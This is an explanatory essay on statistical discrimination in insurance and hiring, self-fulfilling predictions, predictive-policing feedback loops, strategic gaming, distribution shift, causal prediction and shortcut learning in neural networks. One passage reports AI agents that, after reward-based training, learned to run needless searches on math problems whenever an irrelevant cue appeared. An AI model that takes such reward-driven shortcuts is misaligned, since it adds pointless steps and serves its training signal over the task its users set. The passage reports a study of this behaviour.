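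Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, asked 999 Dutch adults to rate ways of setting premiums on a five-point scale. Respondents considered house numbers the least logical basis for a car insurance premium, and rated using odd or even numbers slightly worse than using letters in the house number. They were neutral about whether using age was logical. They rated only driving behavior and the car's top speed as fair.

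Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues also asked respondents whether customers could influence the premium. Ratings of how logical a practice was accounted for 84 percent of the variation in ratings of its fairness, and ratings of customers' influence accounted for 54 percent. These percentages are not a reliable measure of how much more logic matters to people than influence, because "I find it logical that the insurer determines the premium like this" is close in meaning to "I think this practice is fair". Some respondents may also have agreed with every statement more readily than others.

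### Wanting a cause and wanting control

A letter in the house number seems unrelated to driving, and nobody will move house to save €105. People who object to using it in pricing may want an explanation of why it predicts claims, or they may want customers to pay only for what they can control. Some other inputs meet only one of these demands.

About three-quarters of Kiviat's respondents thought it unfair for car insurers to use grocery purchases, even though people choose what they buy. Control evidently isn't enough to make an input seem fair if the choice seems to have nothing to do with driving. Conversely, doctors may understand exactly how an inherited heart condition shortens lives, but a life insurance customer who has one can't do anything about it, and a better explanation of the mechanism wouldn't make the higher premium easier to avoid.

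For young male drivers, measuring the mechanism happens to help with both demands. Distance driven explains much of the difference in claims between men and women, and drivers have some control over this, though less if they need the car for work.

Learning why credit scores predict claims might not make it easier to decide how insurers should use them. If careless people both miss payments and drive badly, the higher premiums mostly fall on people who could have acted differently. If money troubles distract people at the wheel, a woman whose score fell after her husband died may also be more likely to crash. Making an exception for her would make the insurer's prices less accurate, and other customers would have to pay the difference. Whether they should depends on who ought to bear the cost of bad luck, and people could still disagree about that even if they agreed on why credit scores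 predict claims.

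## Can acting on a correlation create it or destroy it?

Some decisions can change the outcome the decision-maker is trying to predict. If employers expect little of a group, for example, its members may have less reason to train. By contrast, an insurer that charges young men more doesn't make them crash more often.

### How employers' expectations can come true

In Kenneth Arrow's version of the theory, employers' expectations create the gap between the groups, and the less trusted group earns lower wages for the same work. In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) assumed equal wages and let employers discriminate in promotions instead, because such unequal pay is illegal and fairly easy to detect.

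Workers in their model first decide whether to train for a better job. Everyone wants the job, but only trained workers can do it well. Training costs vary from person to person, with the same range in both groups. An employer then sees each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker trained, and decides whom to promote.

In a version of one of their examples, the better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training varies evenly among workers from nothing to $10,000. Trained workers pass the test 40 percent of the time, untrained workers fail it 80 percent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains $1,000 by promoting a trained worker and loses $4,000 by promoting an untrained one, so it promotes only people who are at least 80 percent likely to have trained.

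Employers promote everyone who passes and no one who fails, so they can treat the groups differently only when results are unclear. If they promote group A members with unclear results, trained members are always promoted and untrained members are promoted 20 percent of the time. Training then raises the chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, a gain worth $8,000, and the 80 percent of members who can train for less than that do so. If employers don't promote group B members with unclear results, trained members are promoted 40 percent of the time and untrained members never are. Training is then worth only $4,000, so 40 percent train.

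| Per 100 workers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80 | 40 |
| Trained, unclear result | 48 | 24 |
| Untrained, unclear result | 4 | 12 |
| Share of unclear results that come from trained workers | 92% | 67% |
| Promoted | 84 | 16 |

Employers are right about both groups. A worker with an unclear result is 92 percent likely to be trained if they are from group A, which is above the 80 percent employers need, but only 67 percent likely if they are from group B. Employers will see the same pattern in their records every year.

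The gap could have started with a small mistake. Suppose employers first guessed that 60 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B had trained. They would then have thought a worker with an unclear result was 82 percent likely to have trained if from group A and 75 percent likely if from group B, and would have promoted only the worker from group A. Once workers expected this, 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would have trained, so the mistaken belief in a 10-point gap would have created a 40-point gap.

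### Cashiers and biased managers

Low expectations can also affect people who already have the job. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French supermarket chain. A computer program set the schedules, and new cashiers couldn't ask for particular shifts, so they couldn't choose their managers. Glover and colleagues counted cashiers with North African or sub-Saharan African names, about 28 percent of the group, as minority cashiers.

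The managers took an implicit association test, in which they sorted names and adjectives to the left or right of a screen as fast as they could. A manager counted as biased if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side with words such as "incompetent" than when French names did. Glover and colleagues then compared how the same cashiers performed under more and less biased managers. Biased managers might be bad at managing in general, so the researchers measured how much more the minority cashiers' performance changed than the other cashiers'.

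| Measure | Average, all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers of a manager one standard deviation more biased |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed | 1.6% | 1 percentage point more |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Seconds between customers | 28.7 | 1.2 more |
| Minutes worked beyond schedule | About 0 | 3.3 fewer |

On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served about 9 percent more customers than their colleagues. The average minority cashier ranked at the 79th percentile of all cashiers on those days, but at the 53rd percentile over all days. The 79th percentile figure is less certain because only about one shift in nine had an unbiased manager.

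In a later survey, minority cashiers reported that biased managers were less likely to assign them to cleaning, the least popular task. They did not report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse registers. Minority cashiers were also slightly less likely to remember biased managers, and cashiers scanned about 1.5 more items per minute under managers they later remembered. Glover and colleagues think biased managers mostly avoided talking to minority cashiers, who then put in less effort.

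A person's scores on two implicit association tests correlate at only about 0.56. If the difference between the scores is random noise, the true effects of bias are larger than the estimates. More seriously, managers took the test an average of 17 months after the shifts, so some may have become biased because minority cashiers had worked badly for them. Glover and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't rule it out. The study also doesn't test whether low expectations discourage training, since a cashier has the same skills on Monday under one manager as on Tuesday under another.

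Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally well over all days, but this doesn't show that the chain treated them fairly. The minority cashiers' results under unbiased managers suggest that the chain had hired stronger candidates from that group. It may have learned that minority recruits did worse than others with the same qualifications, and held them to a higher hiring standard. If so, the hiring office was relying on an accurate statistic, but the chain's own managers had caused the difference it measured.

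### Treatment that hides a risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One of their programs learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was true in the records because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate was below average.

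In a hypothetical hospital, 11 percent of pneumonia patients die. Among those who also have asthma, the death rate is 5 percent in intensive care but would be 20 percent at home. If the hospital took the 5 percent as a sign of low risk and sent these patients home, 200 of every 1,000 would die instead of 50. A program trained on the new records would correctly predict a high risk for patients with asthma, but only because 150 more of every 1,000 had died.

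The researchers' most accurate programs were neural networks. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a network correctly identified the one who died 86 percent of the time on one set of records, compared with 77 percent for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, but they could see this and change it. They could have corrected the network for asthma too, but they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned, for example about pregnant women.

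Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate but still readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It again linked asthma to a lower risk of death, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that those patients also got faster or more aggressive care.

A readable model helps only if someone questions what it shows. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. If intensive care had been a little less effective, so that asthma patients died slightly more often than average, the rule would have looked sensible but still badly understated the danger of sending them home.

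The same correlation can work well for another purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the original model as correct for actuarial use. A health insurer forecasting deaths needs to know how many patients die with the care they actually get, and its forecast doesn't change that care.

### Patrols and crime records

Police records depend on where the police look. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland.

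Lum and Isaac then ran the records through a published algorithm from PredPol, which sold software for predicting where crimes would happen. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. If the police had followed it in 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, even though estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups. Lum and Isaac also simulated what would happen if the police found 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As the extra crimes entered the records, the algorithm predicted a growing share of crime in the places it had already picked.

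The 20 percent figure was an assumption, and the survey estimates show only roughly where the police could have made arrests. *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, acknowledges that the comparison assumes people commit drug crimes where they live. Dealing may be more concentrated than use, but it would have to be far more concentrated to explain a 200-fold difference.

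*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) models such a loop with balls in an urn. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its color shows the area. The police draw a ball, patrol the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color.

If the areas have the same crime rate, the police never learn this. Say the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, and a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in either area. Out of 100 patrols, on average, 60 will go to the red area and find 6 crimes, and 40 will go to the blue area and find 4. The new records are split 60 to 40, just like the old ones.

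If a patrol has a 10 percent chance of recording a crime in one area and an 11 percent chance in the other, nearly all patrols eventually go to the second area. In the urn model this takes extremely long. Starting from an even split, the records would have to grow more than a thousandfold before two-thirds of patrols went there. The shift is much faster if the police send every patrol to whichever area has more recorded crime. They may then settle on the safer area because of chance early results, and never discover the mistake because they no longer patrol the other one. Ensign and colleagues found that adding crimes reported by residents reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

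The police could correct the error in the urn model by dividing the number of crimes they find in each area by the number of patrols they send there. Six crimes in 60 patrols and four in 40 are both a rate of 10 percent. To do this, the police would need to record where they patrol and send some patrols to every area.

The patrols in this example don't make anyone commit a crime, so only the records are wrong, and a good survey of residents could reveal the error. In Coate and Loury's model, a survey of workers would show that fewer members of group B had actually trained.

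### When people change the input

People can also destroy a correlation by responding to it. Suppose 2 percent of an online shop's Yahoo customers don't pay, compared with 1 percent of customers who use another free email provider, so the shop stops giving credit to Yahoo customers. They can open an account with the other provider in a few minutes. If each group has 1,000 customers and all the Yahoo customers switch, the shop will see 2,000 customers with the same provider, of whom 1.5 percent won't pay, and the email address will no longer help the shop predict who will pay.

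*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game between a "Jury", which chooses a rule for sorting people, and a "Contestant", who knows something about the rule and can change what the Jury sees. The Contestant will do so if the better result is worth more than the money or effort the change takes.

The Jury can plan for this. Suppose a university wants to admit applicants who would score at least 70 on a test without coaching. Coaching costs $100 per extra point and teaches nothing useful, and a place is worth $1,000 to an applicant. If the pass mark is 70, anyone who would have scored at least 60 can reach it for $1,000 or less. If the pass mark is 80, only those who would have scored at least 70 can. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of costs, a Jury can get close to the best possible accuracy by adjusting for coaching in this way.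 But with the higher pass mark, an applicant who would have scored 70 without coaching has to spend $1,000 on it to get in. And if coaching is cheaper for some applicants than for others, the university can't sort them correctly with a single pass mark.

Sometimes the action that changes the input also improves the outcome, a case that *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies. If an insurer charges by distance, some customers will drive less and have fewer accidents. Distance will still predict claims, because driving less reduces the risk. But if the insurer records distance through a customer's phone, a customer who drives without it changes only the measurement.

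A decision-maker has to know whether the input affects the outcome to predict whether a rule will encourage improvement or gaming. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2020 that designing rules that reward improvement therefore involves solving a causal inference problem.

Gaming isn't always bad for accuracy or fairness. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of activists who change certain words or post screenshots to get past automated moderation. If the system was wrong to block them, the gaming corrects its mistake.

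### The same records with different origins

In each of two hypothetical towns, 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B have trained. In the first town, training costs both groups the same, and group B trains less because employers don't give its members the benefit of the doubt. In the second, 60 percent of group B live so far from the only college that training would cost them more than $10,000. Test results, promotions and employers' profits are identical in the two towns, so an employer couldn't tell which town it was in, even with another decade of records.

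In the first town, 80 percent of group B would train if all the employers gave them the benefit of the doubt and they knew it. In the second, the figure would stay at 40 percent until someone built a college nearby. If an employer in the first town defended its policy by citing group B's lack of training, it would be citing a result of that policy. The statistic would be accurate, but only someone who knew how hard it was for each group to get training, or who had seen what happened when employers changed their policy, could tell that it was not an independent reason for the policy.

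Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. They call a prediction stable if it still fits the data after people have acted on it. For group B in the first town, predictions of 40 percent and 80 percent are both stable. So although employers' expectations keep coming true, this doesn't show that group B would train less no matter what employers expected.

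### Can one employer break the pattern?

An employer in the first town could reply that it didn't create the pattern and can't end it, and Coate and Loury agree. If it promotes the 36 of every 100 group B workers whose results are unclear, it will gain $24,000 from the 24 who trained and lose $48,000 on the 12 who didn't. This won't lead anyone else to train, because workers decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet. The employer therefore has to take the correlation as given, although it would still be wrong to conclude that group B is less capable.

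This defense works only for small decision-makers. A police department decides where all its patrols go, and a hospital decides how to treat its own patients. The supermarket chain could have dealt with its managers. Coate and Loury note that a firm whose own workers decide whether to invest in their careers could test its beliefs by trying different promotion standards. Even small lenders may together have a large effect if they all buy the same credit score, because when one rejects a borrower, the others probably will too.

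The employers in the first town would all gain by changing together. Each now earns $16,000 from every 100 workers in group B, and would earn $64,000 if 80 percent of them trained. But a law that requires equal promotion rates can make things worse. If group B is only a tenth of the workforce, the cheapest way for employers to comply is to promote most of the group B workers who fail the test. In the example, untrained members of group B would then have an 80 percent chance of promotion. Training would raise this to 100 percent, a gain worth only $2,000, so just 20 percent would train. Coate and Loury also describe conditions in which such a law is certain to end the stereotype, such as when the test is a poor guide to who trained.

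They expect better results from rewarding workers directly for getting ahead. *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab* (Dianat, Echenique and Yariv, 2018) tested a different policy, paying firms a subsidy for hiring workers from the group they had been avoiding. Subsidies of different sizes and durations all practically eliminated the discrimination, although the researchers had created that discrimination themselves in a simple laboratory market.

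## Does knowing the cause make a prediction last?

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) separates decisions that require knowing a cause from decisions that only need a forecast. A government considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether the dance makes rain more likely. Someone who sees clouds in the morning and considers taking an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely it is to rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather.

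In general, an action can pay off in two ways:

benefit of acting = direct benefit, given the outcome + benefit from changing the outcome

For the umbrella the second part is zero, and for the rain dance the first part is.

Kleinberg and colleagues' main example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful, costs about $15,000 and does little good for a patient who dies soon afterward. They studied 98,090 Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, who had the surgery in 2010. About 4 percent died between one and twelve months later. Among the tenth of patients with the highest risk according to a statistical model, 24 percent died in that period. A surgeon can doubt that these patients should have the operation without knowing why they are at risk. If other patients had taken their places, Medicare would have avoided about 10,500 futile operations, but 38,500 people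 who would have survived the year would have waited longer for surgery.

Setting this year's car insurance premium is also mostly a matter of prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues give bail, lending and choosing teachers as other examples. Deciding whether to restrict night driving or pay for the driving course requires knowledge of causes. Some decisions require both prediction and knowledge of causes. A lender setting an interest rate has to predict default and know whether higher payments would make it more likely. A hospital also needs both when deciding whether to send asthma patients home.

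Even a pure forecast is only useful if clouds keep bringing rain.

### What can change between the records and the next case

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several kinds of distribution shift. In the table, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome.

| Type of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate | P(X) | More customers drive long distances |
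| Label | P(Y) | More customers make claims |
| Conditional covariate | P(X given Y) | More of the people who claim are night drivers |
| Concept | P(Y given X) | Drivers with the same mileage have fewer accidents than before |

These shifts often happen together. If more customers drive long distances, more will make claims, but the insurer's prediction for a driver with a given mileage may still be right. Concept shift makes such predictions wrong. For example, two households with the same income may differ in whether they get food stamps because their states have different rules.

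The relationship between an input and the outcome can change (concept shift) even when the relationship between the underlying cause and the outcome stays the same. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 high-mileage and 1,000 low-mileage customers, and each year 10 percent of the high-mileage drivers and 5 percent of the others make a claim. Toll tags, which pay road tolls automatically, have no effect on accidents, but 800 of the high-mileage drivers have one, compared with 200 of the low-mileage drivers. Then the city introduces a toll on its main bridge, and another 600 low-mileage drivers get a tag.

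| Drivers | Claim rate before the toll | Claim rate after the toll |
|---|---|---|
| High mileage | 10% | 10% |
| Low mileage | 5% | 5% |
| Toll tag | 9% | 7.5% |
| No toll tag | 6% | 7.5% |

The tag no longer predicts anything, although nobody drives differently. More records from before the toll wouldn't have helped the insurer foresee this. But if it had known that the tag was only a proxy for mileage, it could have foreseen the problem when the city announced the toll.

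Causal links can change too. If new brakes prevent half of all accidents, high mileage will add less to a driver's risk than it used to.

### Invariant prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the stability of causes into a method for finding them. They start from the idea that an outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way in every setting:

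Y = g(direct causes, noise)

The causes themselves may become more or less common, but the function g and the distribution of the noise stay the same.

To use the method, a researcher takes data from several settings, tries every possible set of inputs, and rejects any set whose link with the outcome differs between settings. Inputs that appear in all the remaining sets are probably causes. The insurer could compare its records from before and after the toll with those from a rural region where more people have a high mileage. The tag alone fails because its link with claims changed. Using no inputs also fails because more people make claims in the rural region. Mileage passes both alone and combined with the tag, so it is the only input in every set that passes.

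The theory requires that the set include every direct cause and that nothing change how the outcome itself comes about. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that there are no hidden confounders. If the set is incomplete, even a genuine cause can have an unstable link to the outcome. Suppose driving at night also causes accidents but the insurer doesn't record it. If high-mileage drivers mostly commute in one region and deliver food at night in another, the same mileage will go with different claim rates in the two regions.

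### Must anyone who adapts well understand the causes?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. An agent here is any decision-maker, human or machine. They measure its performance by its regret:

regret = expected payoff of the best policy − expected payoff of the agent's policy

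If the agent has no regret under any of the shifts, someone who knew all its choices could work out the exact causal relationships among everything that affects the payoff. If its regret is small, they could work out an approximate model, which might miss some weak causal links. The errors in the model grow roughly in proportion to the regret.

To see how choices can reveal a causal model, suppose an insurer profits only from drivers with less than an 8 percent chance of making a claim. We ask whether it would insure a randomly chosen driver if an outside force gave some share of all drivers a high mileage and the rest a low one. An insurer that knows the causes will say yes until the share reaches 60 percent, because

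0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%

If we instead ask the insurer about handing out toll tags at random, its answer won't depend on how many drivers get one. The answers show that mileage affects claims and tags don't, and we learn something about how much mileage matters from the point where the insurer's answer changes. The proof uses many such switching points to reconstruct the whole model.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must do well under all "local interventions", which are changes that fix or alter a variable without regard to the others, and under random mixtures of them, even when it can't observe the variables being changed. It knows what has changed but must adapt without retraining. The best decision must depend on the circumstances, and the theorem excludes some finely balanced cases in which a cause makes no difference to the expected payoff. Richens and Everitt also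 assumed that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved a similar result without that assumption in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms. An insurer's task is usually easier, because it may face only a few changes, such as new tolls or higher fuel prices, and can update its prices every year. The theorem doesn't imply that the insurer needs a full causal model to handle those changes, or that it should ignore inputs that aren't causes.

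### Sixteen tests on real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, checked whether causal inputs predict better in new settings. They used 16 tasks with data about people, such as predicting who has diabetes, is unemployed or votes. For each task, they trained models on some groups or places and tested them on others. The diabetes models, for example, were tested on people of a different race from those in the training data.

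Nastl and Hardt sorted the inputs using published research and help from a medical practitioner. They called an input causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider set of "arguably causal" inputs also included possible causes. For diabetes, education and past smoking counted as causal. Obesity and diet were only arguably causal, because diabetes can change a person's weight and eating habits. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", meaning diabetes contributes to it.

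In all 16 tasks, the models that used every input were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original and new settings. In seven tasks, they also lost significantly less accuracy in the new setting than the models that used only causal inputs. In all five tasks that had inputs caused by the outcome (anti-causal inputs), adding these to the causal ones improved predictions in the new setting. Methods designed to find stable links did no better than ordinary methods using the arguably causal inputs.

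Nastl and Hardt's strictly causal sets were often tiny. The one for predicting deaths in hospital had five of the 7,491 inputs. In seven of the 16 tasks, the models limited to these sets made nearly the same prediction for everyone, so they may have failed mainly because they had so little information. The wider sets of arguably causal inputs are a fairer test. For unemployment, 21 of the 26 inputs were arguably causal, and the model using all 26 still predicted at least as well as the one using those 21.

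Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random selections of inputs for each task. Almost none did significantly better than using all the inputs. The exceptions all came from the task of predicting whether students would answer a question correctly, and all of them left out the skill the question tested. That skill clearly affects whether students answer correctly, so the exceptions don't support choosing only causal inputs.

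### Why did using everything work better?

One explanation is that the settings weren't different enough. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied to Nastl and Hardt with a simulation. In a simplified version of it, the outcome depends on a causal input x and a non-causal input r:

y = x + s × r + noise

The number s is the strength of the link with r, and equals 1 in the training data. If x, r and the noise are independent and each have a variance of 1, the average squared errors in the new data are:

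| Value of s in the new data | Error using both inputs | Error using only x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (link unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (link gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (link reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The model with both inputs predicts better until the second link loses half its strength. So a correlation can weaken a lot and still be worth using, but using it does serious damage if it reverses. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt also found that causal inputs predict best only after a strong shift.

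Machlanski and colleagues re-examined three of the tasks where causal inputs had done worst. Many inputs classified as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income-prediction task, had links to the outcome that changed a lot between settings, while many classified as non-causal had stable links. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some inputs or missed some confounders. The theory can therefore still hold, but it is less useful in practice, because few insurers or employers would classify their inputs more carefully than Nastl and Hardt did. Insurers and employers can't assume that a link will last because the input seems to be a cause.

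Reddy and colleagues also blame hidden confounders. Suppose tired people drive differently and have more accidents, but nobody records tiredness. If more people are tired in the new setting, the links between driving habits and accidents may change. Buying a lot of coffee at service stations doesn't cause accidents, but it might improve predictions because it's a sign of tiredness. In one of their simulations, a hidden confounder produced Simpson's paradox, so a model trained on the pooled data got the direction of a link wrong. Adding a proxy for the hidden factor improved the predictions.

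Nastl and Hardt suggest that a new setting may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both settings, the best predictor in one is also the best in the other. They also cite evidence that smaller classes helped students in Tennessee much more than in California, so causal effects vary from place to place as well.

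Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) that most of the leading datasets for such tests don't contain shifts in which relying on spurious correlations would make a model less accurate. They recommend using data from before and after a major disruption, such as a pandemic. Their argument is a good reason not to treat the existing results as evidence about disruptions. But many decision-makers mostly face ordinary changes, such as a move to a neighboring state, and Nastl and Hardt's results are still relevant to those.

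Good average results can also hide failures. Models that do better in the original setting usually do better in a new one too, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* identifies groups of similar cases for which the opposite was true. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data and irrelevant inputs can cause the same reversal. An insurer that checks only its overall accuracy in a new region could therefore miss a group of customers for whom its prices are badly wrong.

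### Using causal knowledge without discarding everything else

More recent methods have had more success by using causal ideas to decide how much to rely on an input. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, studied 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China. Drugs called vasopressors raise blood pressure in any hospital. Patients who get them are also more likely to die, because doctors give them to the sickest patients, but the strength of that link depends on each hospital's policy.

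Their method, anchor regression, keeps all the inputs but penalizes a model whose predictions are too high on average in some hospitals and too low in others. It improved predictions in new hospitals, especially those that differed most from the hospitals in the training data. The value of outside data also depended on how many local patients a hospital had records for. A hospital with very few should use the outside model unchanged, one with more should adjust that model to its own patients, and one with enough no longer needs the outside data.

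*CAFE* (2026) describes a program that builds new inputs from an estimated causal model. When its developers artificially altered the test data, its performance fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest methods based on correlations. But the developers chose alterations that left the causal mechanisms intact, which favors a causal method. The program also kept 91 to 95 percent of its performance on real data when they moved it from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (2026) reports better predictions in new settings from choosing inputs that give a low average error with little variation between settings.

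In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) asked when causal knowledge helps someone who already has a few cases from the new setting. Suppose doctors want to predict skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin, so its link with the disease may change. A second symptom's link with the disease may or may not be stable. The doctors could rely only on the causes of the disease, or also use the second symptom.

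A few cases from the new population can settle this if one choice predicts much better than the other. In the linear models that Kostin and colleagues studied, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (difference in prediction error)

Halving the difference therefore doubles the number of cases needed. If the difference is too small for the number of cases available, no method can reliably use the causal knowledge to improve predictions. Large shifts tend to create large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful after a large shift.

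### When is a correlation worth the risk?

An insurer that can't be sure a correlation will last still has to decide whether to use it. Suppose that using it brings a gain G if it holds and a loss L if it fails, compared with the best alternative. If the chance of failure is p, the average result is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is positive when

p < G ÷ (G + L)

If G is 2 and L is 10, the insurer should use the correlation only if the chance of failure is below 2/12, or one in six. G depends on the best alternative. If the insurer can easily ask customers whether they live in a flat, the letter in their house number adds almost nothing, so G is close to zero and even a small chance of failure is too much.

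Knowing why a correlation holds can change the estimated chance that it will fail. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the toll tag will stop predicting claims next year. Using the tag would then lose 1 on average. If the insurer learns that the link can fail only when the city introduces a new toll, and the city always announces tolls in advance, the insurer can use the tag in years without a new toll and gain 1.5 on average. In a year with a new toll, the estimated chance of failure rises above 25 percent, so the insurer should stop using the tag. An untested explanation is less useful because the insurer may be watching for the wrong thing.

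Monitoring reduces the loss. Suppose the loss of 10 would build up evenly over a year, but an insurer that checks its claims would notice the failure and stop after three months, losing only 2.5. If the checks cost 0.5 whether or not the link fails, G becomes 1.5 and L becomes 3.

Stopping doesn't undo the harm already done, but some decisions are easy to reverse. If the insurer can refund the customers it overcharged, and this reduces the remaining loss by 2, L falls to 1.

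| Safeguards | G | L | Use the correlation if the chance of failure is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 17% |
| Monitoring | 1.5 | 3 | 33% |
| Monitoring and refunds | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |

The rule assumes that only the average result matters. Having many customers normally evens out an insurer's luck, because their accidents are mostly unrelated. But if a correlation fails, it fails for all of them at once, so a cautious insurer should insist on a lower chance of failure than the rule allows. The rule also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them, and the insurer may keep the gain while its customers bear the loss.

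Semmelweis could act with little understanding of why hand washing worked because G was large and L was small. An employer that rejects applicants because of an unexplained correlation has fewer safeguards than an insurer. It has no record of how those applicants would have performed, so it may not notice that the correlation has failed, and it can't give them back the years they would have spent in the job. It would therefore need better evidence that the correlation will last to justify using it.

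## How do machine-learning models learn spurious correlations?

Insurers and employers usually choose their inputs, so people can dispute the use of a toll tag or a house number. A machine-learning model that works from images or text learns patterns from millions of pixels or words, and its developers may not know which patterns it has learned. When a model relies on a spurious correlation instead of the feature its developers intended, researchers call the correlation a shortcut.

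A well-known example is Waterbirds, a set of images that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. A model has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training images, 95 percent of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95 percent of the landbirds have land.

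| Training images | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | About 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | About 180 | About 3,500 |

### How training produces a shortcut

A neural network is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an image into a prediction. During training, a program feeds it labeled images, measures the error in its predictions, and nudges every weight in whichever direction reduces the average error. It repeats this many thousands of times. The average depends on how common each group of images is:

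average error = sum over all groups of (group's share of the images × error in that group)

Nothing in this procedure separates a bird from its background. Suppose that, partway through training, the network can classify birds by shape with 90 percent accuracy in every group. Relying on shape alone would give an average error of 10 percent. Relying on the background alone would misclassify every image in the two rare groups but none in the two common ones, for an average error of 5 percent. Training therefore pushes the weights toward relying on the background.

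The network can also combine background and shape, but the background will still outweigh fairly good evidence from shape. Suppose a bird in front of a forest has a bill that is nine times as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. Only 56 of the roughly 3,550 birds with a land background are waterbirds, so the odds that this is one of them are 9 × 56 to 3,500, or about 1 to 7. A network that minimizes average error will classify it as a landbird.

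The background becomes less useful as the network gets better at recognizing shapes. But networks tend to learn easy features first, and a patch of blue is probably easier to detect than the shape of a bill. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a network learned one shortcut in Waterbirds faster than the birds' true type, and another more slowly. The network's earliest predictions were the same for every image, which is also a shortcut because more than three-quarters of the birds are landbirds.

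Models learn shortcuts more easily when the correlation is stronger, and there may be a threshold below which they rarely learn them. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes AI agents, programs that can use tools such as a search engine, that were rewarded for good results during training. An irrelevant cue in the training prompts tended to accompany one kind of task. The agents learned to run needless searches on math problems that contained the cue when the cue and the task matched in at least 80 percent of examples. They rarely did so when the match was 70 percent or less. The threshold may differ for other cues.

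Once a network classifies the common groups correctly, most of its remaining errors are on the 240 or so images where the background is misleading. It can reduce those errors by learning more about shape or by memorizing the particular images. The table shows the results when Sagawa and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest accuracy.

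| Ordinary training | Worst group, training images | Worst group, new images | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to completion | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Stopped early | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |

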